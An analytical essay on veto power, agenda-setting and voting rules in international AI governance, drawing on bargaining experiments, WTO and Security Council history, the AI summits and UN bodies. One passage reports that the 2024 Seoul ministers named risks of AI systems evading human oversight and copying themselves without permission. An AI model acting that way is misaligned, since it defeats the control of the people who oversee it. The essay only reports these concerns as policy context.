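Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared groups of three that divided money with and without a veto player. In some groups, the sum shrank by 50 percent after each failed proposal, and in others by only 5 percent, according to Sung's earlier *Dissertation abstract* (2007). The Baron–Ferejohn bargaining model gives an idea of what to expect. Let *v* be the veto player's expected share before anyone knows who will propose, and δ the fraction of the money that survives a failed round. Each of the other two can then expect (1 − *v*)/2. A veto player who gets to propose needs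 one other vote and can buy it from either of them. The others always need the veto player's vote and must pay δ*v* for it. If all three are equally likely to propose:

*v* = ⅓ × [1 − δ(1 − *v*)/2] + ⅔ × δ*v*, which gives *v* = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ)

A veto raises a member's expected share from a third to 43 percent when half the money disappears after each failure to agree, and to 84 percent when only a twentieth does. If none disappears, the veto player gets everything, a result that Eyal Winter published in 1996. A veto is worth most to someone who loses little by waiting, when the others cannot go ahead without them.

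In the experiment, veto players who made the proposal kept more than other proposers did, but less than the model predicts. The model also predicts immediate agreement, but groups with a veto player took longer to agree than those without, especially when delay cost little. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this research, attributes most of the extra delay to proposers without a veto, whose first proposals often failed. This may be because, under the formula, such a proposer would have to offer the veto player about 80 percent of the money when delay costs little, and some would understandably try offering less. Members without a veto were also much more willing to compromise than those with one.

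Sung suggested curbing veto players by limiting their right to propose, for example by keeping them from chairing committees. In an additional treatment that separated the two powers, the veto mattered more than the right to propose. Keeping veto players from the chair would therefore reduce their advantage but leave most of it in place.

These committees each made only one decision. A treaty usually stays in force until its members agree to change it, and *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) studied committees that work this way. Ninety-six students in San Diego, in groups of three, divided 60 tokens worth $2 in each round. A new division needed the votes of the veto player and one other member. If it failed, the group kept the previous division. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a probability of 50 percent in some sessions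 and 75 percent in others.

Nunnari's model predicts that the veto player will gradually take almost everything. It needs only one partner at a time, so it can take from the richer of the other two, give part of that to the poorer one to win its support, and keep the rest. The students behaved much like this. When a veto player's proposal passed in the sessions with longer games, the richer member lost 17 tokens on average, the poorer one gained 9 and the veto player gained 8. Once a veto player had at least two thirds of the tokens, the group almost never left that kind of division. But roughly equal divisions lasted longer than the model predicts. In the longer games, 80 percent of them survived the next round, compared with 55 percent in the shorter ones.

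In theory, how far this goes depends on the other members. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* finds that these members can protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares. Nunnari also shows that a veto player who may never propose can keep its initial share but not increase it. These results give states bargaining over funding or seats on a panel a reason to care about the first agreement and to be wary of separate deals later. They apply less to a safety standard, because a state with a veto has no obvious way to take strictness from one member and give it to another.

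Under unanimity, everybody has a veto. In a 2013 experiment that the survey describes, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared unanimity with majority rule in groups of three. The theory again predicts immediate agreement under both rules, but the groups that needed unanimity took longer to agree. They also gave all three members a share, whereas majorities mostly paid only as many people as they needed. In 2015 Miller and Vanberg added groups of seven. Delays were more frequent in the larger groups under majority rule but equally common in both sizes under unanimity, so the four additional vetoes did not visibly increase delay.

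When Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let members of unanimity groups exchange messages, delays became much rarer and the divisions more equal. Most of the messages were public and concerned fairness, while members of majority groups haggled over votes in private. Talking carried no penalty in that experiment, but in a 2020 experiment by Merkel and Vanberg, every second of conversation raised the risk that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Unanimity then led to longer conversations and more breakdowns, especially when a breakdown would leave some members better off than others, as it would in talks on frontier AI.

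Delay can be useful when the benefit available to a group rises and falls over time. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) finds in theory that, in such cases, all members share an interest in waiting for a better moment if decisions require unanimity, while under majority rule some may accept a poor deal now because they fear that the next coalition will exclude them.

In 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between the difficulty of reaching a decision and the harm of being outvoted. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), which reports an experiment based on their model, found that groups tended towards less restrictive voting rules when decisions were hard to reach and being outvoted did little harm. With frontier AI, many governments could reasonably claim that decisions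 are hard to reach and that being outvoted would do them great harm.

### When powerful states can leave

Unlike experimental subjects, large states can walk out and start a rival committee. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), took decisions by consensus, but Richard Steinberg argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that the resulting agreements often favored large economies over small ones. If so, consensus did not give all members equal power. The United States and the European Community usually worked out proposals between themselves, discussed them with a small group of selected countries, and then brought the rest a text that was difficult to reopen.

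Steinberg's main case is the Uruguay Round (1986–1994), in which many developing countries objected to new obligations on intellectual property and services. The United States and the European Community combined all the agreements into one package under a new organisation, the WTO, and withdrew from the old GATT. A country could still withhold its consent, but it would then lose its existing legal guarantee of access to the world's two largest markets.

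On the scale of the earlier example, a state at 20 that faces a no-deal outcome of 10 accepts nothing above 30. If it would also lose something valuable by refusing, such as export markets, it will accept some outcomes above 30. The powerful states could therefore get their way without abolishing the veto, by changing what would happen if someone used it. Steinberg argues that they supported the consensus rule partly because open discussion showed drafters which terms the other states would accept.

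This worked because the United States and Europe agreed with each other and controlled something the others badly needed. The next set of trade talks, the Doha Round, began in 2001 and never produced a comparable package, partly because China, India and Brazil had become important enough to hold out. In AI, control over access to advanced chips or leading systems might give similar leverage, mainly to the United States and to a lesser degree China, but those two have not agreed on a package for the others to accept.

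Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) applies a related argument to a formal veto. The five permanent members of the Security Council can all block a resolution, but they differ greatly in what they can do without the Council. In Voeten's model, a superpower may act alone or with its allies if the others refuse its proposal. When its threat to do so is credible, the others have to compare the proposal with that action instead of the status quo.

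In the three-state example, where the no-deal outcome is 10, the state at 80 can get no more than 30 because the state at 20 would veto anything higher. If the state at 80 could bring about 60 by acting alone, the state at 20 would accept any text up to 60. Suppose acting alone also had drawbacks as bad for the state at 80 as 15 points of distance. That state would then accept anything from 45 upwards, so any text between 45 and 60 would suit both states at least as well as unilateral action. The state at 20 might still use its veto to win a concession, but it could no longer keep the rules at 30 or below. If the drawbacks were worse than 50 points of distance, the state at 80 would prefer the no-deal outcome, and the others could safely ignore its threat to act alone.

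NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo showed that threats to bypass a veto can be real. Russia and China opposed authorising force and could veto it in the UN Security Council, so the alliance bombed Yugoslavia without a Council mandate. After the bombing, the Council authorised an international security presence in Kosovo, with China abstaining.

In Voeten's model, outside options help a superpower that wants to act when others want to stop it. In negotiations on frontier AI, they mostly help governments that want few rules, because those governments already get much of what they want when talks fail. A coalition that wants strict rules can regulate its own companies and set conditions for selling in its market, but it can't make laboratories in another country submit to tests.

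### Measurement, side payments and membership

Veto-player theory is easy to apply after the fact, which makes it hard to test. In a critical review of the research, Ganghof (2003) notes that the theory's basic idea, that actors with a veto will block policies that go against their interests, is plausible from the outset. But if the only evidence of a state's interests is that it blocked the text, the explanation is circular. A proper test needs a measure of preferences independent of the vote. Official statements made before the talks are one possibility, but governments exaggerate their reluctance to get a better offer.

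Scholars can disagree even about who the veto players are. The theory seems to imply that the US Congress should pass fewer important laws when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress. David Mayhew counted significant laws and found no such difference. Tsebelis replied that the filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 of the 100 senators to end, forces the parties to cooperate on most important bills even when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. This is a reasonable answer, but he gave it after Mayhew's finding. Researchers studying the AI talks face the same temptation to identify a hidden veto player only when a text fails.

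Side payments can make an agreement possible where the simple example rules it out. When the no-deal outcome was 40, three states with vetoes could not agree to move. Moving to 50 would leave the state at 20 worse off by 10 points, but the states at 50 and 80 would gain 10 each. If those two share the cost of providing money, chips or technical help worth 15 points to the state at 20, all three come out ahead. A concession on another issue can have the same effect. Such deals work only if the states have something to trade that both sides value and the recipient trusts the promise.

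Some research supports this. In an experiment that the 2020 survey attributes to Christiansen and colleagues, groups of three chose a public policy, and some groups could also distribute private benefits. First proposals were much more likely to pass in those groups. *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, by Anesi and Bowen, models a committee that must choose repeatedly between a risky reform and a safe alternative. Without veto players, even a small amount of redistribution lets members experiment with reform as much as they should, but with veto players they need a larger amount. However, payments also give a government that would have agreed anyway a reason to object until someone pays it.

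The most serious limit on applying the theory to treaties is that states are free to stay out, which also limits the agenda-setter. If the state at 20 lost its veto, the others could adopt rules at 80, but those rules would not bind it.

*Veto power and coalition formation in the commons* tested a similar choice with groups of five players who shared a resource that they could overuse. In one version, a randomly chosen player picked the members of a coalition, and they could not refuse. In the other, they could refuse and make a counter-proposal. All five ended up in a single coalition more often when nobody could refuse. International law offers very few ways to force states into a coalition. A formal veto therefore matters less to a state with the leading AI companies, because the others need that state anyway, than to a state they could easily do without.

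## Who sets the agenda in the AI talks?

Since 2023, the governments that host AI summits have set the agenda, chosen whom to invite and decided what the draft declaration contains. Successive hosts used that position to shift the focus of the main summit series from catastrophic risk towards investment and access to AI. They had much less control over what other governments did afterwards, because the declarations are not binding.

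A summit host only partly resembles the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. That setter needs the consent of a pivotal voter, but at a summit each government decides for itself whether to sign, so none is pivotal.

The host often has to choose between a text it likes and a long list of signatures. Suppose three governments favour 20, 50 and 80 on the earlier scale of strictness, and each will sign any text within 30 points of its preferred position. A host at 80 can write a text at 80 and get one other signature, or a text at 50 and get both. The text at 80 would fail if adoption required unanimity, but a summit can issue it without the signature of the government at 20.

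### From catastrophic harm to voluntary measures

| Summit | Host | Main subject | Governments and organisations behind the text | Leading states missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China |
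| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | AI in the public interest, work, energy | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Access, adoption and development | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None |

The British hosts at Bletchley Park chose the safety of frontier AI as their subject and got China and the United States to agree to the same text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems through misuse or a failure of human control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made modest commitments to build shared evidence about the risks, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The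 text also had plenty about innovation and developing countries, so later hosts did not have to introduce those subjects.

In Seoul, the hosts put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, but the ministers' text went further on severe risks than Bletchley had. Australia's Department of Industry reproduces it in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers named AI systems that could evade human oversight, copy themselves without permission, or help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China had joined the Bletchley text but is on neither of the Seoul lists of countries. Brazil and Ireland also left, while Mexico and New Zealand joined.

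The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. In the copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the word "risks" occurs once, in a sentence about the integrity of information. A short paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and notes the resulting voluntary commitments. The rest is mostly about digital divides, open AI systems, jobs, energy and the environment. The Seoul ministers had set themselves a deadline, but nothing obliged the next host to include their unfinished work in its statement.

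By the Delhi summit, the words "safety" and "risk" had disappeared from the declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. A section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation. Concerns about child safety, national security and loss of control did not reach the official outcome, although Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people discussed them in the corridors with greater urgency than ever.

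Hosts most resemble the setter in the model in their power to keep a subject off the agenda. But it matters whether they dropped safety because they wanted to or because they expected the United States to insist. For Paris, the timing suggests the choice was at least partly France's own. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni 2024) noted that the French preparations had played down safety in favour of economic growth. It was published in October 2024, a month before the US election that brought Donald Trump back to office.

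Csernatoni also calls the summits "pageantry", meaning ceremonial meetings that produce symbolic texts. If she is right, control of their agenda matters little. The clearest evidence against this comes from Seoul, where 16 companies promised to test their systems, protect them against theft and publish plans for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, says a civil society group found after the deadline that six companies had fully kept the promise, four had partly kept it and six had fallen short. That is a poor result for a safety commitment, but better than one would expect from a purely ceremonial summit. Companies also made promises in Delhi, but on new subjects chosen by the host. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages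 that developers have neglected.

### Refusals in Paris, endorsements in Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement but gave different reasons. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. The US government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

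*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. A comparison of the two lists shows that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing, though absence alone does not prove that a country refused.

In the simplest version of the setter model, a setter who knows what the others will accept never makes an offer that fails. The Paris refusals do not contradict this, because the offer did not fail. France kept its text, although two governments refused to sign it. France would also have struggled to win over both by making the text stricter or weaker, since one wanted more on security and the other wanted less on international governance and inclusivity.

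France had consulted widely beforehand. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group, chaired by Singh and Verdier for India and France, that brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months to seek points of consensus and map what AI governance should cover. Three days before the summit, the Council of the EU circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to its member governments. The only notable change afterwards replaced a sentence about this mapping work with a vaguer one about discussions in international forums, and the main decision left to leaders when they arrived was whether to sign.

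The Delhi summit followed the same pattern. The Council of the EU sent out a revised *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 10 February, eight days before the dates in its title, and its wording is almost identical to the final version. The word "revised" implies that governments had seen an earlier draft, so objections could have changed the text before then. The final declaration appeared a day later than expected. Since the wording hardly changed, the delay may have had more to do with collecting endorsements than with drafting. The list of endorsers kept growing after the declaration appeared. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) counted 86 countries at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government reference page, later listed 91 countries and organisations.

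The United States and the United Kingdom were both among the endorsers, although Ajey Lele, writing in The Wire before the summit, had seen little sign that either would reverse its position from Paris. He did correctly expect India to seek a non-binding text and to judge its success by how many countries, and which ones, endorsed it.

The Delhi text was easier for Washington to accept. It omits the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "governance" and the references to the United Nations, all of which appear in the Paris statement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, could therefore reject centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit without contradicting the declaration his government endorsed. India and the United States were also growing closer on other matters. Nolan reports that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the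 sidelines of the summit. It is hard to tell whether the wording or the wider relationship mattered more to the US endorsement.

The British endorsement is more puzzling. The British government gave two reasons for refusing to endorse the Paris text, and both should have ruled out the Delhi text too, which is less specific about global governance and does not address the hard questions of national security at all. Perhaps refusing was easier in Paris because the United States also refused, or perhaps the government had objections that it preferred not to explain. After the Paris refusal, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

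India got the subjects it wanted onto the agenda and secured nearly every important signature, but there is little evidence that it got anyone to accept something they disliked. India did not want binding rules, and the United States had little reason to object to a text about adopting AI because its companies sell most of the leading systems. Testing a host's agenda power would require a case in which the host wants something that a powerful participant does not.

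### The military AI summits

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held earlier the same month in A Coruña, Spain, was a better test. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit in The Hague in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The summits cover military uses of AI in general, not only autonomous weapons.

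The earlier REAIM texts set out broad principles. The third, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), invited governments and others to start putting those principles into practice. Its 20 points included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed it. Although the text was still not legally binding, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

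Others joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsers. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute for international studies, counts more than 50 endorsements for the first REAIM text and more than 60 for the second. The A Coruña declaration was also the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. China had already not endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, so the American refusal was the bigger change.

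About two weeks later, both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration. Evidently they would sign a non-binding AI text with almost no commitments, but not one with somewhat more. This suggests that a host loses signatures by including specific commitments, even ones no court could enforce. But military subjects are more sensitive, which could explain much of the difference. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) gives another possible reason. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate over any joint agreement.

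Spain could still publish its text without the United States or China, as France published the Paris statement without the United States. RSIS doubts whether there will be another REAIM summit and argues that any successor should do more than produce outcome documents.

### Using a presidency

Governments can also set an agenda through a rotating presidency, which doesn't require them to negotiate an invitation list. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. In the Seoul Declaration the following year, leaders promised to keep supporting the code's use and acknowledged the process's "Friends Group" of countries. All seven G7 members were among the ten countries behind that declaration, so Japan's text was easy to bring into the summit. The Paris statement still listed the process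 among existing initiatives, but the Delhi declaration does not mention it.

In 2026, France held the G7 presidency and the United States held the G20 presidency. A presidency's power over the agenda works differently for a government that wants new commitments than for one that doesn't. France could put AI on the G7's programme, but it needed the United States to agree to every sentence of a communiqué. The United States could leave AI governance out of its first draft for the G20. Other members could protest by refusing to consent to the whole text, but they could not add a commitment on AI that the US government opposed.

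The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly among its members, and three of them used it to hold formal meetings on AI before the Council returned to the subject in September 2026. The United Kingdom called the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea held the third in September 2025 as the main event of its presidency, with President Lee Jae Myung in the chair. Members also held informal meetings, which need no formal place on the agenda. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on disinformation and hate speech, and Greece, France and South Korea organised another on peace and security.

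South Korea had considerable influence over the discussion because it chose the subject and wrote the concept note, the paper that explains a debate's purpose to members. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the note's questions, such as how the Council could use its existing powers to address the misuse of AI. Members did not have to vote on these questions, and none of the three meetings produced a decision. A presidency cannot produce one on its own. It can schedule a debate without risking a veto, but any permanent member can veto a substantive resolution.

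Members disagreed about whether AI was the Council's business. Some wanted it to anticipate threats from new technology, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised bodies. Russia worried that the Council might pre-empt talks on digital security and autonomous weapons, including those in the forum where Russia can withhold consensus. In the September debate, Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in making rules for AI in armed conflict, and China called for consensus on global governance. The American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. Nine months earlier, under its previous president, the United States had convened the Council to discuss AI.

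The UN Security Council can agree on matters related to AI when the wording is mild enough. In October 2024 it adopted a Swiss-drafted statement committing it to consider scientific advances more systematically. The statement helps a future presidency justify another meeting on AI, but does little to settle what that meeting should decide.

### How few governments do the choosing

Agenda-setting power in the AI talks is concentrated in a few countries, but not mainly in those with the leading AI companies. The United Kingdom called the Council's first AI meeting, hosted Bletchley four months later, co-chaired the Seoul summit and co-hosted a REAIM meeting. South Korea hosted or co-hosted three summits, chaired the Council's 2025 debate and, with the Netherlands, drafted a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Neither the United States nor China hosted any of the four main summits. Both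 could affect an agreement's value by joining or staying away, so they had less need to host.

Most countries have joined the AI talks only recently, if at all. ITU judged in 2025 that a small number of countries dominate agenda-setting and that more than 100 have no meaningful voice in AI governance. Before the Delhi summit, 63 of the 193 UN members had endorsed at least one text from the main summit series. The published Delhi list raised the total to 94, still just under half. Only 18 countries are on the lists of all four summits, counting the ministers' text for Seoul, and Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries among them. The United States is missing from the Paris list and China from the Seoul list.

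Signing a declaration doesn't show that a country influenced it, so these figures probably overstate how many countries had a say. The UN's Global Dialogue reached further. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting in July 2026 had never taken part in a debate on AI, as the Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

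People who doubt that a small group of countries controls the agenda can cite what newer hosts have done. India co-chaired the Paris summit, and ITU credits India and the African Union with an active part in shaping its outcome. India then hosted its own summit, where neglected languages and access to computing power became central subjects. Kenya co-hosted the military AI summit in Seoul. Brazil chaired the BRICS group of large emerging economies in 2025, when the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gave the United Nations a central role. When Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced that his country would host the next summit, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

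These governments changed what the meetings discussed but had less success in changing the distribution of power over the technology. Nolan estimates that the United States and China hold roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and observes that the Delhi declaration called for wider access but avoided this problem. India's choice of subject also suited the leading AI states, since wider adoption brings them more customers.

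In November 2026, Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with more than 250 participants. At the close, Prime Minister Mia Mottley and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent testing of advanced systems and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Mottley also wanted governments to be able to switch off AI systems they had bought. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The comparison with Delhi is not entirely fair, because the hosts issued a political appeal and the UN had announced beforehand that the meeting was not meant to create uniform world rules. Still, a small state was able to put safety back on a summit agenda two years after larger hosts had begun to move away from it.

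### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in the main series on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", which is broad enough to fit almost any text. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit. It plans preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. For the summit itself, the government will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government.

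Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants a joint declaration that the United Arab Emirates can develop further when it hosts in 2028. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that he favours minimal regulation and would let companies set most of the standards. If he keeps to that position, the Geneva talks could produce another text that everyone can sign.

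Members of the Swiss parliament are trying to change the host's plan. In October 2026, representatives of all six parliamentary groups demanded that the government put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Their motions would instruct the government to seek internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable systems, along with independent evaluation and verification. On 19 November the government said it was ready to accept the motions but gave no reason, as cash.ch reported in *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council, the lower house, still had to vote, and a motion binds the government only once both chambers have adopted it. If both do, Switzerland will have to ask the United States and China for more than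 they accepted in Delhi, and Rösti will have to weigh stronger terms against losing signatures.

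## What can a UN majority achieve when leading AI states object?

A majority in the UN General Assembly can set up institutions, appoint people to them and put its views on record, even if the United States votes against it. It cannot make any government or company change how it handles AI systems. Between September 2024 and November 2026, UN members took four connected decisions on civilian AI, and agreed less with each other over that period.

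| Date | Decision | Result | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact promises a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI | No vote | Accepted | Accepted |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 creates both | No vote | Did not object | Welcomed the consensus |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining | Against | Welcomed the panel |
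| November 2026 | Second Committee approves a Russian text on both bodies | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining | Against | Against |

### From a promise to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in 2021, and governments negotiated it in 2024. They disagreed about what role, if any, the UN should have in AI. According to the United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN's work, some wanted a light touch that would leave room for markets and innovation, while others wanted stronger safeguards for human rights. Many cared most about capacity-building, meaning help with the skills and technology that poorer countries lack. This was many delegations' first serious negotiation on AI. The foundation credits informal briefings with making agreement possible, but it ran some of them itself, so it has a reason to rate them highly.

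In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a regular policy dialogue and a scientific panel similar to the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month, committing the UN to creating both but leaving their design for later.

That order changed the bargaining because, once leaders had made the promise, failing to agree in the next round meant breaking a commitment, which is harder to defend than refusing to start something new. The United States had accepted the Compact under President Biden, but Donald Trump was president by the time the Assembly had to carry it out.

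Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on what became resolution 79/325. One dispute was over who should control the panel. According to CSIS, many developing countries insisted on states' right to shape it, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. The resulting arrangement partly accommodates both positions, because the Secretary-General recommends experts to serve in a personal capacity and the Assembly appoints them.

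Statements made after the August 2025 adoption suggest who had compromised. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned the others not to take this as a retreat on capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a place for companies and civil society in the Dialogue.

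The final design also kept the new bodies weak, and CSIS calls the outcome a "minimum common denominator". *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", a place to exchange experience and discuss the panel's findings, with no power to draft treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Military uses of AI are outside its scope.

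This is roughly what veto-player theory predicts when everyone has to agree, although unanimity was not required here. Spain and Costa Rica could have put a more ambitious text to a vote and probably won. They sought consensus instead, which gave the most reluctant governments more influence over the content than their votes alone would have, but produced a text that no government had formally opposed.

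It is less clear why the United States let it through. The White House was already hostile, having complained of "burdensome regulations" from international bodies in its AI Action Plan a month earlier. The United States was also willing to stand alone. On the day it let the AI text through, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, which passed by 114 votes to 1. Perhaps American officials thought the AI text too weak to be worth opposing.

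### The vote on the panel

If so, they had changed their minds by February. The Assembly still had to appoint the panel's members, and in December 2025 it put the appointments on its agenda without objection, according to an automatic transcript (UN, *General Assembly*, 2025). The Secretary-General's office had advertised for experts, and an independent review helped narrow more than 2,600 candidates to a list of 40.

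When the list came to the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN, the US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

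The panel's job is to publish an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It cannot regulate anything. The American objection makes more sense as a warning that such reports might lead to international rules, and the United States may be right, because many of the panel's supporters want them.

The vote passed with 117 states in favour, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. The objection prevented the panel from being welcomed unanimously but did not otherwise affect it.

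The procedure came close to the single offer in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The Secretary-General proposed one list, and members voted on all of it at once. Lederer reported for the Associated Press, in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, that Ukraine objected to one name, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine supported the panel but could not vote on him separately, so it abstained on the whole list. Choosing 40 people out of 2,600 is a substantial power, and the vote hardly tested it. But the Secretary-General had good reason to anticipate complaints. Mexico's delegate praised the list's balance of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development, and a list without that balance might have met more opposition.

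Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel. They serve as individuals, so they did not need their government's approval. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, about three weeks after President Trump's term ends.

Governments kept trying to influence the panel after appointing it. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". The panel issued a preliminary report around the end of June. According to IT-Online, a South African technology news site, the report's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do.

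### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met a week later, on 6 and 7 July. The president of the General Assembly had chosen Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs the previous October. They spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the meeting.

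The submissions show how much the agenda depends on who sets it. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. If the companies, researchers and civil society groups had been able to vote, the Assembly's later texts on AI might have had a different emphasis. Over 500 submissions agreed that the process should continue after July, though people who write to a UN consultation are likely to want it to continue.

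Governments also differed on whether to mention human rights. The blog EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statement from the G77 and China, but explicit references in those from the EU and Australia. The split was not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan left human rights out of its statement and Uruguay, which had spoken for the G77 in February, included them in its own. EJIL: Talk! considered universal access to AI technology the recurring theme most likely to produce real commitments.

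Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, is more critical. The United States and China both attended, which was at least progress for the Americans, who had skipped the launch, but neither showed much interest in collective commitments. Contentious subjects, such as corporate monopolies, mass surveillance and military uses, got less attention. Komaitis also complains that governments remained at the centre while companies and civil society were only consulted, and quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who said that some of the major frontier developers had not attended.

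The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs. No state had to approve it, so none could block or weaken it, but it also committed nobody to anything. The summary may still matter later because, according to Oweke, it will feed into consultations among governments on common priorities, along with the summary from the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Those consultations will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, which he expects between October 2027 and August 2028.

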